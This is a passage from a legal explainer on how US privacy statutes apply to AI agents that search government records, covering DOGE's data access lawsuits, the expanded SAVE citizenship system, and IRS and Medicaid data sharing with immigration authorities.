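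This test is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to check one household, and the agent follows an old address into the files of three people who used to live there. The caseworker needed the first file but probably not the others. The agency would answer that her job includes finding unreported income and that the agent was following a reasonable lead. The outcome could depend on how broadly the agency describes her duties, as it did in much of the litigation over DOGE's access to agency data. This defense is weaker when an agent works through the whole database overnight, because no employee has asked for any particular file.

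It is also unsettled whether a contractor's staff fall under this exception for agency employees. Subsection (m) treats them as agency employees "for purposes of" the criminal penalties, which suggests that they are not employees for other purposes. But an agency that lawfully hires a company to run its records system must be able to let the company's staff see the records. A routine use for contractors avoids the problem and requires a public notice and an account of the disclosures, so it is the better basis for both the agency and the contractor.

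### Searching by meaning

AI systems often search records by meaning, while older databases find a file by its number. The software converts each passage of text and the user's question into lists of numbers, then looks for passages whose lists are close to the question's. An employee could ask for "people who seem to live with a working partner" and get a list of names without entering anyone's name.

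The Office of Congresswoman Trahan argues that the definition of a system of records fails to account for such queries. The weakness predates AI, as a federal privacy commission described in 1977 how the Veterans Administration had searched by psychiatric diagnosis, age and other traits to produce lists of names for another agency.

The criticism is correct for some systems but too broad. A plain-English question that includes someone's name still retrieves information by name. The definition of a system of records also applies to a group of records rather than to a single search. Clerks routinely retrieve records from the main benefits database by Social Security number, so it remains a system of records when an agent searches it some other way.

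The main gap concerns new collections. Suppose a contractor copies millions of letters and case notes into a separate index, and the agent searches it only by meaning. The agency could argue that the index is not a system of records and therefore requires no public notice. The recipient would answer that the Fifth Circuit has protected information taken from a covered record and placed in a new document. That precedent should prevent the agency from disclosing the contents freely, but it offers less support for requiring the agency to publish a notice about the index and let people see what is in it. If the agent starts looking people up in the index by name, the agency's argument fails, whatever the system's designers intended.

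### When an inference becomes a record

If an agent infers that the recipient has a job and writes that into her file, that inference is almost certainly a record. The definition covers "any item" of information about an individual, and the accuracy rules would make little sense if false statements weren't records.

Courts disagree about how broadly to read the definition of a record. According to a summary of the cases by Trahan's staff, the Second, Third and Fourth Circuits include anything linked to a person by an identifier, while the Ninth and Eleventh require the information to reflect a quality or characteristic of that person. The D.C. and Fifth Circuits require information that is "about" the person. In one case, the D.C. Circuit held that a system for tracking labor disputes was not a record about the examiner whose initials appeared in it. "Ineligible: unreported wages" next to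 the recipient's name is a record under all three tests.

It is less clear whether the Privacy Act covers inferences that the agent never files. The agent may infer that a woman is pregnant while deciding which document to open next, then discard the inference. The Act defines "maintain" to include "use", so she could argue that the agency maintained the information for as long as the agent relied on it. The agency would say that a passing calculation is no more a record than an idea in a clerk's head. The agency's position seems stronger for working notes that disappear within seconds. If the vendor saves those notes for testing and can find them by her case number, they look much more like a system of records, provided the agency controls them.

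### Tax, Social Security and medical records

Some records are covered by stricter laws. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless the code specifically allows a disclosure. The IRS may share them with contractors for tax administration, and certain benefit programs may receive income data to check eligibility, but there is no general exception for useful projects. Tax law is also clear on two points that are difficult under the Privacy Act. Return information includes data that the IRS itself prepares about someone's possible tax liability, so an AI agent's suspicion of fraud is covered. Unauthorized inspection is also a crime, even if the person who looked told nobody.

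Social Security records have had legal protection since 1937, when the program's first regulation barred staff from disclosing them. Congress put the rule into the Social Security Act two years later. Another provision makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if the government obtained them under a law passed since October 1990. It binds federal and state employees and "any other person" with access, which should include a contractor's staff. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on this provision in the SAVE case. The government did not dispute that the disclosures fell within the prohibition, but it argued that people could not sue over it and that another law permitted the disclosures.

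The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs medical information held by health plans, most health care providers and the companies that process their claims. It covers Medicare, Medicaid and the veterans' health system. An AI vendor that handles patients' information for a covered organization is a "business associate". It must sign a contract limiting what it does with the data, and regulators can penalize it directly, which the Privacy Act does not allow. But when a hospital sends a claimant's file to the Social Security Administration, which is not a health plan or provider, the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, not HIPAA, govern the agency's copy.

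### Privacy assessments and security

Under the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency must complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The PIA describes what the agency will collect, why, who will receive it and how the agency will protect it. This duty doesn't depend on how anyone retrieves the information, so it would cover the index that an agent searches only by meaning. The agency must usually publish the PIA, but it can identify a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Outsiders also struggle to enforce the requirement. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that a privacy group lacked standing to sue over a missing assessment.

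The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their systems, including those that contractors run for them, in proportion to the risk. Inspectors general or outside auditors evaluate each agency's program every year. The law would require controls on the agent's login and on the vendor's servers. It does little to restrict what records are used for, so even a secure system can use medical records for an illegal purpose.

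### Records held by states

The Privacy Act generally does not apply to the state agencies that run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food assistance. The U.S. Department of Justice lists dozens of rulings to this effect and notes that federal funding makes no difference. The Act therefore did not cover Michigan's MiDAS. One provision, however, bars state and local governments from denying someone a legal right or benefit for refusing to give a Social Security number, unless a federal statute requires the number or the agency already required it under rules adopted before 1975. They must also say how they will use the number.

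A patchwork of other laws covers the rest. Federal statutes on Medicaid and food assistance restrict what states may do with recipients' information. HIPAA covers state Medicaid programs, and states that receive tax data must accept federal safeguards. When a state receives federal records for a matching program, it must follow the same rules on verification and notice as a federal agency. Some states, including California and Minnesota, have their own versions of the Privacy Act, but others provide much less protection. Many states have recently passed consumer privacy laws, but these typically exempt government agencies.

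### Getting to court

Several of these statutes give people no right to sue, and the Privacy Act authorizes court orders only to let people see or correct their own records. So someone who wants to stop an agency from sharing data usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that allows federal courts to set aside unlawful agency action.

The plaintiff must challenge a "final agency action", which means the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. The D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that a policy of disclosing confidential information without notice qualifies. In 2026 it found no final action in a memorandum explaining how agencies would carry out disclosures that a statute already authorized. A single query by an AI agent would probably not be final action either. A plaintiff would do better to challenge a decision to let the agent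 search the benefits database, or a notice announcing a new routine use.

The APA also applies only where there is no other adequate remedy in court. The government argues that this rules out most Privacy Act claims, because Congress chose which remedies to put in that statute. Some judges in Washington have dismissed claims that duplicated those remedies. In the SAVE case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on a 1988 D.C. Circuit decision to reject the argument for claims about future disclosures and missing notices. The court's reading seems better, because otherwise nobody could get a court to stop an illegal disclosure before it happened. The rule is more of an obstacle for someone who only wants her own payments back. Social Security claimants, for example, can appeal through a separate system that ends in federal court, and a judge would expect them to use it.

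A plaintiff who gets past these hurdles can argue that the agency's action violated any of the statutes above, even one that gives her no right to sue. She can also argue that the agency skipped a required step, such as the 30 days for comments, or that its action was "arbitrary and capricious," meaning that it ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or failed to explain a change of policy.

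The last ground suits AI systems because it concerns what officials knew and considered when they decided. In the worked example, an agency that relied on the agent's overall accuracy and never asked how many of the flagged people were eligible would have trouble showing that it had considered the problem. A court could then order the agency to stop using the agent. The court could not award damages under the APA, and it could not use the APA to give orders to the company that built the system, because the statute covers only federal agencies.

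## What did the courts decide about DOGE's access to agency records?

In early 2025, unions and privacy groups sued to keep DOGE staff out of several agencies' databases. Although the lawsuits concern access by people, they matter for AI because judges had to consider who inside government may open millions of files at once, and who can sue over unauthorized access. A federal appeals court has since held that people can sue over unauthorized access alone, and a trial judge has ruled that one agency broke the Privacy Act. No appeals court has finally decided whether DOGE's staff needed the records.

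### The Social Security case

The president told agency heads in the executive order creating DOGE to give it "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), DOGE staff asked for records that identified individuals. Judge Toby Heytens recounts in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) that a standoff followed, career officials resigned, and a new acting administrator granted the access. The records included bank details, earnings, family court papers and mental health histories. According to the evidence at the time, the DOGE team at SSA consisted of five special government employees (temporary appointees) and six people on loan from other agencies.

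Three organizations with a combined seven million members sued, led by the public employees' union AFSCME. They argued that giving DOGE the records was itself unlawful, whatever its staff did with them. Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, issued a temporary restraining order on March 20, 2025, and replaced it on April 17 with a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case ends. DOGE staff had to delete the identifiable data they held, remove any software they had installed and stay out of the agency's code. Once trained and vetted, they could still use anonymized data and the specific identifiable records they needed.

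The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the injunction, but the Supreme Court suspended it on June 6, 2025. The justices listed the four factors courts weigh in such requests but did not explain how they applied. They wrote that the agency could give the team access "in order for those members to do their work". The suspension was to last until all appeals over the injunction ended.

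Fifteen Fourth Circuit judges then heard the appeal together and decided it on April 10, 2026. Nine held that the plaintiffs had probably shown standing, the concrete injury that federal courts require. Nine voted to cancel the injunction, but only three judges were in both majorities.

| Judges | Had the plaintiffs shown standing? | Should the injunction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Heytens, Diaz, Harris | Yes | No |
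| King, Gregory, Wynn, Thacker, Benjamin, Berner | Yes | Yes |
| Wilkinson, Niemeyer, Agee, Richardson, Quattlebaum, Rushing | No | No |

### When access alone is an injury

The government relied on *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that breaking a law does not by itself injure anyone. The harm must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally let people sue over. The plaintiffs, whose files at the credit bureau TransUnion contained inaccurate information, compared their injury to defamation. Defamation requires publication, so those whose files the company had not sent to anyone lacked standing.

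Heytens compared the access at SSA to a different wrong, intrusion upon seclusion. Someone commits it by intentionally prying into another person's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, such as by opening their mail or going through their wallet. The intrusion itself is the harm, so the intruder can be liable even without telling anyone what they found.

The government replied that the plaintiffs did not object when other SSA employees saw the same records, so they could not be injured when DOGE employees saw them. Heytens answered with a hypothetical about a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient is injured even though the janitor works in the same office. The plaintiffs' theory was that "DOGE is the nosy janitor", and a court assumes that plaintiffs are right about the law when it judges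 standing.

Judge Julius Richardson disagreed. He argued that this kind of harm comes from knowing that someone is targeting you, but here a few more employees had general access to a vast database. He noted that all the standard legal examples involve targeted snooping. Heytens responded that entering someone's land is a trespass even if the owner is away, and that he could not see why invading millions of people's privacy should be easier to defend than invading one person's.

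Richardson's approach would make it very hard to challenge an AI agent that works through a whole database, since such an agent may not single anyone out. Under Heytens's approach, the recipient in the benefits hypothetical could probably sue if the agency gave unauthorized people access to her file. It is less clear whether she could sue if only software opened it, because every example in the case involved a person snooping.

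### Why the injunction still failed

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must also show that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. According to Heytens, the plaintiffs had not explained why later remedies would be inadequate, since the Privacy Act allows damages for intentional or willful violations and a court could eventually order the DOGE team to destroy the data. He also noted that the Supreme Court's suspension of the injunction would remain in force whatever the Fourth Circuit decided, so the injunction could not currently protect anyone.

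The argument about damages seems weak. In 2012 the Supreme Court limited damages under the Privacy Act to proven financial loss, and few people lose money because a stranger has read their medical records. Judge Robert King objected in his dissent that the case concerned continuing access to extremely sensitive data, which a later payment could not undo. The argument about destroying the data is better, but it works only if the agency knows where the data went.

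The other six judges who voted to cancel the injunction agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but they thought the Supreme Court had already settled the matter by suspending the same injunction. Richardson cited *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), in which the justices said that their interim orders should "inform" how lower courts use their discretion in similar cases. Judge James Wynn replied that an order without reasons binds lower courts only as to its result, and that the suspension expressly left the appeal for the Fourth Circuit to decide.

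### What SSA later admitted

On January 16, 2026, four months after the Fourth Circuit heard the appeal, SSA told Hollander that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. King's dissent summarizes the admissions, which all concern 2025:

- On March 3, a DOGE team member emailed the Department of Homeland Security a file believed to contain personal information about roughly 1,000 people. The team member copied in DOGE staff outside SSA.
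- From March 7 to 17, team members shared SSA data through a server run by Cloudflare, a private company. SSA had not authorized this.
- On March 24, a team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states.
- SSA did not fully cut off the team's access until about noon on March 24, four days after the restraining order, and a team member searched for personal information that morning. SSA later gave team members access to other personal records from March 26 to April 2 and from April 9 to June 11.

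SSA said it had seen no evidence that data reached the advocacy group. It could not tell whether the people copied on the email had the password to the encrypted file, what data had gone to Cloudflare, or whether the data was still there.

Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but said his court had to review the evidence that Hollander had when she issued the injunction. King answered that the corrections described the facts at that time, and that ignoring them rewarded the government for giving a judge false information. His argument is persuasive for events before April 17. But which evidence the court reviewed made little immediate difference, because the Supreme Court's suspension would have kept the injunction from taking effect either way.

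Two whistleblowers have made more serious allegations. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, reported that DOGE staff had copied the agency's main database of more than 450 million Social Security numbers to a cloud system that SSA did not oversee. A government lawyer told the Fourth Circuit there was no evidence that anyone had compromised the copy, but Borges had said he could not check because he was locked out. In January 2026 a second whistleblower reportedly told SSA's inspector general that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have copies of two databases and planned to share them with his new employer, a government contractor. Neither report was part of the evidence on appeal, and Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson warned his colleagues against treating the second as established while an investigation was under way.

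The case is now back with Hollander. On April 13, 2026, she restarted the case and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Order*, 2026). Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that she later refused the government's request to withdraw that permission. She has not yet made a final ruling on whether the access was lawful.

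### Education, Treasury and personnel records

The American Federation of Teachers and others sued over DOGE's access to records at the Education Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland listed the data involved, which included income, assets, citizenship status and relatives' finances. The court granted a preliminary injunction, but a Fourth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 for the government in 2025.

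Richardson wrote that opinion too. Besides doubting that the plaintiffs had standing, he described a "multiplicative problem". A plaintiff who must win five independent issues and has a 75% chance on each has only a 24% chance of winning them all (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). But legal issues often overlap. If a judge who agreed with the plaintiff on one issue would agree on all five, the plaintiff's chance of winning them all would still be 75%.

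In the Social Security case, nine judges told trial courts not to multiply probabilities in this way, partly because people are bad at estimating them. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum replied that lawyers routinely put numbers on their chances when deciding whether to settle. The nine judges also overruled the panel's view of standing, but did not address what the panel had said about whether DOGE staff needed the data.

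The decision on standing soon helped other plaintiffs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued over OPM records and, according to its *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026), Treasury payment-system data. The government conceded that the Fourth Circuit had rejected its standing argument. On July 29, Judge Rossie Alston let all eight claims continue in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2026). The two-page order does not separately discuss the group's constitutional privacy claim.

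The plaintiffs won their clearest victory in New York, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. OPM*. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote granted the unions summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that she found violations of the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure. The government defeated a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers.

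The unions' account of what happened is in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which cites OPM's internal records. OPM gave 16 DOGE staff administrative access to at least 14 computer systems, starting on the president's first day in office. Many received it before completing basic cybersecurity training, and some career technology staff lost access that would have let them see what the DOGE staff were doing. On January 27 the acting director wrote that OPM had no "immediate plans to change anything" but might need to move quickly.

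The government argued that the case was moot because DOGE staff no longer had access to the plaintiffs' records. It also said OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared their data. The unions pointed to testimony from a former OPM technology chief that OPM employees had extracted personal information for DOGE staff at least twice. Cote rejected the mootness argument. She had reasoned in an earlier ruling that OPM could drop its new safeguards once the lawsuit ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. She has not yet decided what relief, if any, to order.

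### Did DOGE staff need the records?

The government relies on the need-to-know exception, arguing that DOGE staff were agency employees who needed the records to modernize computer systems and find fraud and waste. Someone who repairs a database may need to see what is in it. According to Richardson, the SSA team received the same ethics and privacy training as other employees and the same access that dozens of them already had. In the Fortune article *Judge*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Elon Musk, then DOGE's leader, as saying that the government is vulnerable to fraud because "these databases don't talk to each other".

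The government also objects to judges supervising these choices. In a similar case about the Labor Department and two other agencies, it argued in *Defendants reply in support of defendants cross motion for summary judgment* (2025) that the plaintiffs had not identified any final agency action that a court could review. The concern behind this argument is reasonable, since agencies give employees access to records every day and a judge knows much less than a manager about what a software project requires. According to The Jackpot's *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*, Richardson's panel in the teachers' case stressed DOGE's "broad and open-ended duty" to improve technology across government. Employees with broader duties can plausibly claim to need more records.

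King reached the opposite conclusion on the same question. SSA's own employees had long updated its systems and looked for fraud under rules that limited them to the minimum access necessary and to anonymized data where possible. The agency never clearly explained why DOGE staff could not work the same way. At most, its evidence suggested that the work might take longer. King also disputed the claim about training, writing that SSA had opened its records without requiring the standard training or background checks.

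Five other judges joined King's dissent, but the Fourth Circuit did not rule on need. Heytens based his decision on irreparable harm, and Richardson listed several difficult questions in these cases, including how to evaluate an agency's claim of need. The Supreme Court's remark about letting team members "do their work" suggests some sympathy for the government, but the justices did not say whether they had considered the exception.

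Cote did decide the question. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a press release from an organization representing the plaintiffs, quotes her as writing that "IT modernization does not necessarily require access to confidential" personal information. Rogelberg reports that Cote found earlier modernization projects had not required such access and that the government never connected the access to the staff's responsibilities. Cote also wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of OPM's actions.

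Cote's approach seems better than accepting an agency's description of someone's job. Congress limited the exception to employees who need "the record", and that limit would mean little if a general duty to improve efficiency justified opening every file. Under her approach, managers can still give access to anyone whose task requires it. But it is one trial judge's ruling, and a higher court could reject it. If it survives, an agency that gives an AI agent permanent access to a whole database just in case it proves useful will have trouble relying on the exception.

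### Employees or outsiders?

Most of the important rulings in these cases concerned statutes, and state action was not the main dispute. DOGE is a government body, and its staff used access that agencies had officially granted them. Their conduct was therefore the government's own, whether they worked for SSA, OPM or DOGE itself, and any constitutional limits applied to it.

Employment status mattered because the need-to-know exception covers only an agency's own officers and employees. If a DOGE engineer worked for OPM, OPM could share a record that he needed for his duties. If he really worked for DOGE, OPM was disclosing the record to another agency and needed either another exception or the consent of the person the record was about.

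It was often unclear whether DOGE staff were agency employees. The unions' memorandum says that at least ten of the 16 DOGE staff at OPM also appeared on a roster of people working for DOGE. One was officially a senior adviser at OPM but was not paid by OPM and was also assigned to DOGE. In the Labor Department case, Judge John Bates found in March 2026 that the evidence on employment status was too disputed for either side to win without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* quotes his concern that DOGE may have structured these relationships so that its affiliates "were not employees of the Agencies". Even if all the DOGE staff at OPM were genuine OPM employees, the exception would not apply under Cote's finding that they had no job-related need for the records.

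Whether an AI vendor is a state actor is a separate question from whether its engineers are civil servants. Lawyers may argue about the first for years, but the answer to the second is normally a clear no. An agency that did not want to rely on a routine use for contractors could hire the engineers temporarily, as agencies did with some DOGE staff. It would then have to show that the engineers in fact worked for the agency and needed each record.

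### Was anyone running AI on the data?

The public record contains little about AI use on this data. None of the six opinions in the Fourth Circuit's Social Security decision mentions AI tools. The admissions that King lists concern searches, file sharing, a shared workspace and a "data visualization tool", none of which has to involve AI. Cote's reported findings concern who received access to OPM's records and how well the agency protected them.

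Claims that DOGE used AI come mainly from the press. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software. The government's inventory of AI uses omits DOGE's, so it cannot show whether such claims are true. Hollander has allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony, which may reveal what software the SSA team used.

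## May federal agencies combine their databases?

No federal statute generally permits or forbids agencies to combine their databases. An agency needs a legal basis for each transfer of records from another agency. Since 2025, courts have ruled on transfers of Social Security, tax, Medicaid, food-aid and voter records, with mixed results. These disputes concern linked databases rather than AI, but they matter for AI because an AI agent can combine only the records it can access.

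The leading case is about SAVE, Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the system's 2025 expansion was illegal, but in September the Supreme Court let the government keep using the expanded system during the appeal.

### The order against "information silos"

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", meaning records that one agency holds and others cannot see. It directs agency heads to authorize agencies to share and consolidate records, and to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records so that those officials can look for waste, fraud and abuse. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data that private companies store for the states.

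These instructions apply only as far as the law allows. A president can withdraw agency policies that hinder data sharing but cannot repeal the Privacy Act or the tax code by executive order. The order therefore explains why so many transfers began in 2025, but it is weak evidence that any of them was lawful.

The order responds to a real problem. GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and some of it succeeds because the agency making a payment cannot see another agency's records. After Congress passed a statute giving Treasury access to Social Security's full death records, Treasury reported preventing or recovering more than $31 million in improper payments in five months. Linking databases can also spare people trouble, since an office that can confirm someone's citizenship in seconds does not need to ask for a birth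 certificate. But the Treasury example also suggests that agencies can get permission from Congress first.

### What changed in SAVE

According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the status of noncitizens applying for certain benefits. For nearly four decades, officials usually looked up one person at a time by immigration file number. SAVE generally could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because Homeland Security had no file on them.

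A second executive order, of March 25, 2025, directed Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration (SSA) to help states check voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15 and launched the new system a week later. They made three changes:

- SAVE now covers people who are citizens by birth.
- It searches SSA's master file, so users can look people up by Social Security number, or by its last four digits.
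- Users can upload a list and check everyone on it at once.

Queries to SAVE rose from about 25 million in fiscal year 2024 to 200 million in 2025. More than 1,300 federal, state and local agencies use the system, and 27 states use it to check voters.

To run a check, a state uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. SAVE sends it to SSA, which reports whether each item matches its records, what those records show about the person's citizenship and birthplace, and whether the person has died. If the person appears to be a noncitizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and staff may review the result. Without that number, the automated search stops and SAVE asks the state for more information. Under Homeland Security's standard agreement, states are to ask the voter for proof of citizenship whenever SAVE returns anything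 other than "U.S. citizen".

### Citizens whom the records list as foreigners

SSA's citizenship data goes out of date because an immigrant who gets a Social Security number and later becomes a citizen does not have to tell SSA until she needs a new card or claims a benefit. SSA has said the data is accurate for its own programs but warned that it may not be current for other uses. In internal reviews in July and September 2025, Homeland Security also predicted "incomplete or false results" and described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

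Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* reports that states used SAVE to check more than 67 million registered voters before the June ruling. SAVE flagged thousands as possible noncitizens, and later investigations found that many were eligible citizens. The site specializes in voting litigation and opposes the program, so its count of voters checked is more useful than its unquantified claim that "many" of those flagged were citizens.

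The numbers from Texas are firmer. Its secretary of state announced in October 2025 that a check of more than 18 million voters had found 2,724 possible noncitizens, or about 0.015%, so mistaken flags were very rare as a share of all voters. But in Travis County, which includes Austin, an independent investigation found that 25% of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute that figure in court. The figure covers only one county, and the true share of citizens among those flagged there may be higher, since some of the others may also have been citizens who had never needed to prove it.

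Four naturalized citizens who belong to the League of Women Voters said Texas then gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two did so and stayed registered. The state canceled the registrations of the other two, who were still off the rolls when they gave evidence. The Privacy Act's rule on verifying computer matches did not protect them because it covers federal benefits, not voter registration.

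### Why the district court set the system aside

The League, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the modified system and the two public notices that described it. She decided the case on statutory grounds, so she did not decide whether linking the records also violated the Constitution.

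Sooknanan held that the system broke the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, and that this alone was enough for the plaintiffs to win. She also relied on the Privacy Act, because checking voters was not a compatible "routine use" of information that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had collected to pay benefits and establish who may work. The government argued that SSA issues Social Security numbers and so never "collected" them. Sooknanan replied that a number becomes part of a record once SSA attaches it to someone's name and other details. The government also argued that agencies have long used the numbers to identify people, but she did not think this explained why SSA had collected the data.

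The agencies had also skipped the required advance notice. Homeland Security published its notice inviting comments on October 31, 2025, five months after the system launched, and SSA published its own on November 12. Sooknanan also concluded that the agencies had acted arbitrarily because they never considered people who had given SSA their information, or had left it out of date, without knowing that it could affect their right to vote.

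The government's broadest defense relied on a 1996 immigration law. One provision requires Homeland Security to answer state inquiries about a person's citizenship or immigration status. Another forbids officials from restricting the exchange of such information with Homeland Security. Sooknanan saw no conflict with the privacy statutes, since the department had answered inquiries for decades without SSA's data. She also noted that the same 1996 law created a temporary program for checking workers' Social Security numbers, with strict limits on what SSA could reveal. Congress would have had little reason to set those limits if the general provisions already let SSA share everything.

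### Is confirming a number a disclosure?

The government appealed and asked Sooknanan to suspend her ruling during the appeal. It argued for the first time that SAVE complied with the Social Security Act. She refused on July 8. In her opinion explaining why (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), she noted that government lawyers had given her about a day and a half to decide before they would go to the appeals court.

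On September 4 the D.C. Circuit also refused a stay, 2 to 1. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judge Robert Wilkins held that the government had raised its new arguments too late and had ignored Sooknanan's invitation to present them properly. They considered the arguments anyway and found them too weak to justify a stay.

The ban covers only records that officials obtain or maintain under laws passed since October 1, 1990. In dissent, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that it does not apply to SSA's core records, because SSA issues Social Security numbers under a 1935 law and collects evidence of citizenship under a 1972 law. He added that Congress passed the ban together with provisions letting other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, collect the numbers. The majority answered that SSA keeps adding entries to its files and that later laws changed how it does so. Nobody had shown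 which entries SAVE used or which laws governed them. Katsas's reading is plausible, and it could defeat the Social Security Act claim once the court has full briefing.

The other argument was that SAVE discloses nothing protected, because a state supplies the name and number itself and gets back only the person's status. Katsas agreed. The majority thought confirming a number could amount to disclosing it, because confirmation removes any doubt that the number belongs to that person. When a state enters only the last four digits, SSA also sends Homeland Security the full number. If the majority is right, an agency cannot avoid disclosure rules by having software answer "match" or "no match" instead of sending the file.

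Katsas addressed the Privacy Act, which the majority did not rule on. In his view, a use of data is compatible with the original purpose unless it conflicts with or frustrates that purpose. He thought SAVE would pass even the stricter test that other courts apply, since SSA and the states both use the data to establish whether someone is eligible to work, vote or receive benefits. Defining the purpose that broadly would mean the compatibility rule rarely stops agencies from sharing data, because they collect much of it to decide who is eligible for something.

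Katsas argued more convincingly that the late notices no longer justified shutting down the system, because the violation ended once the agencies had published them and allowed 30 days for comments. But this reasoning would let an agency start a program in secret and publish the notice only after someone sues.

He also thought the harm to voters was modest because citizens could stay registered by proving their citizenship, and at worst one more federal agency would know their Social Security numbers. That seems to understate the harm to the two Texans who lost their registrations.

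### A conflicting order in Florida, and the Supreme Court's stay

Several states had sued Homeland Security in Florida in late 2024, complaining that the old version of SAVE was too limited to answer their inquiries. The department settled in November 2025 by promising to allow searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. After Sooknanan's ruling, the department switched those features off, and on July 7, 2026, the Florida court ordered it to restore them for the four states in that case.

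Katsas thought this put the government in an "impossible position". The majority was less sympathetic because Homeland Security had signed the settlement while the Washington lawsuit was under way. The Florida court enforced the settlement and did not rule on the privacy claims, though it said it disagreed with Sooknanan's conclusions. The League and the privacy group joined the Florida case and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

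The government took the case to the Supreme Court on September 8. The justices suspended Sooknanan's order on September 25 in an unsigned opinion, according to the docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Stella reports in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* that the dissenters accused the majority of ignoring real harms to voters.

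A month earlier, the Supreme Court had granted a stay in *Trump v. California* (2026), a dispute over a later executive order on elections. According to the D.C. Circuit, the justices reasoned that an ordinary appeal would leave the government no time to carry out the order before the election. The D.C. Circuit thought SAVE was different because federal law already bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. Katsas replied that the law may still allow decisions about individual voters and does not limit SAVE's other uses, such as checking eligibility for Medicaid or housing aid. Now that the November election is over, the 90-day limit no longer prevents states from using SAVE for systematic removals.

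The stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court resolves any request to review that decision. Until then, the government can run the expanded SAVE, which also lets it obey the Florida order. Courts decide whether to grant a stay partly by predicting who will win the appeal, so this one is a bad sign for the challengers, but it does not settle whether the system is lawful. The D.C. Circuit ordered a faster schedule for the appeal and appears not to have ruled yet.

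### Tax records and immigration enforcement

One exception to the tax code's confidentiality rule allows the IRS to give some information to agencies investigating crimes. In April 2025, Treasury and Homeland Security signed a memorandum under which immigration officials could ask for the addresses of people under criminal investigation. The officials later requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

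In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that immigrant groups could not challenge the memorandum as a final agency action because it only explained disclosures that the tax code already authorized.

Taxpayers fared better in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, a separate lawsuit over what the IRS actually did. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the address-sharing policy in November 2025. The tax code requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address, which helps ensure that the request is about a particular person. The IRS had accepted requests with missing or inadequate addresses. In February 2026, while the case was on appeal, she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times.

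The two rulings are consistent because a statute may allow an agency to answer requests about identified suspects without allowing it to run a list of 1.28 million names through its database. An AI agent would make running the list much faster, but for each person on it, the IRS would still need a request that meets the tax code's conditions.

### Medicaid and food-aid records

In June 2025 the federal health department gave Medicaid data from several states to the Department of Homeland Security, and about 20 states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked immigration officials from using the plaintiff states' data, mainly because neither department had explained why it was abandoning a long-standing policy against such sharing.

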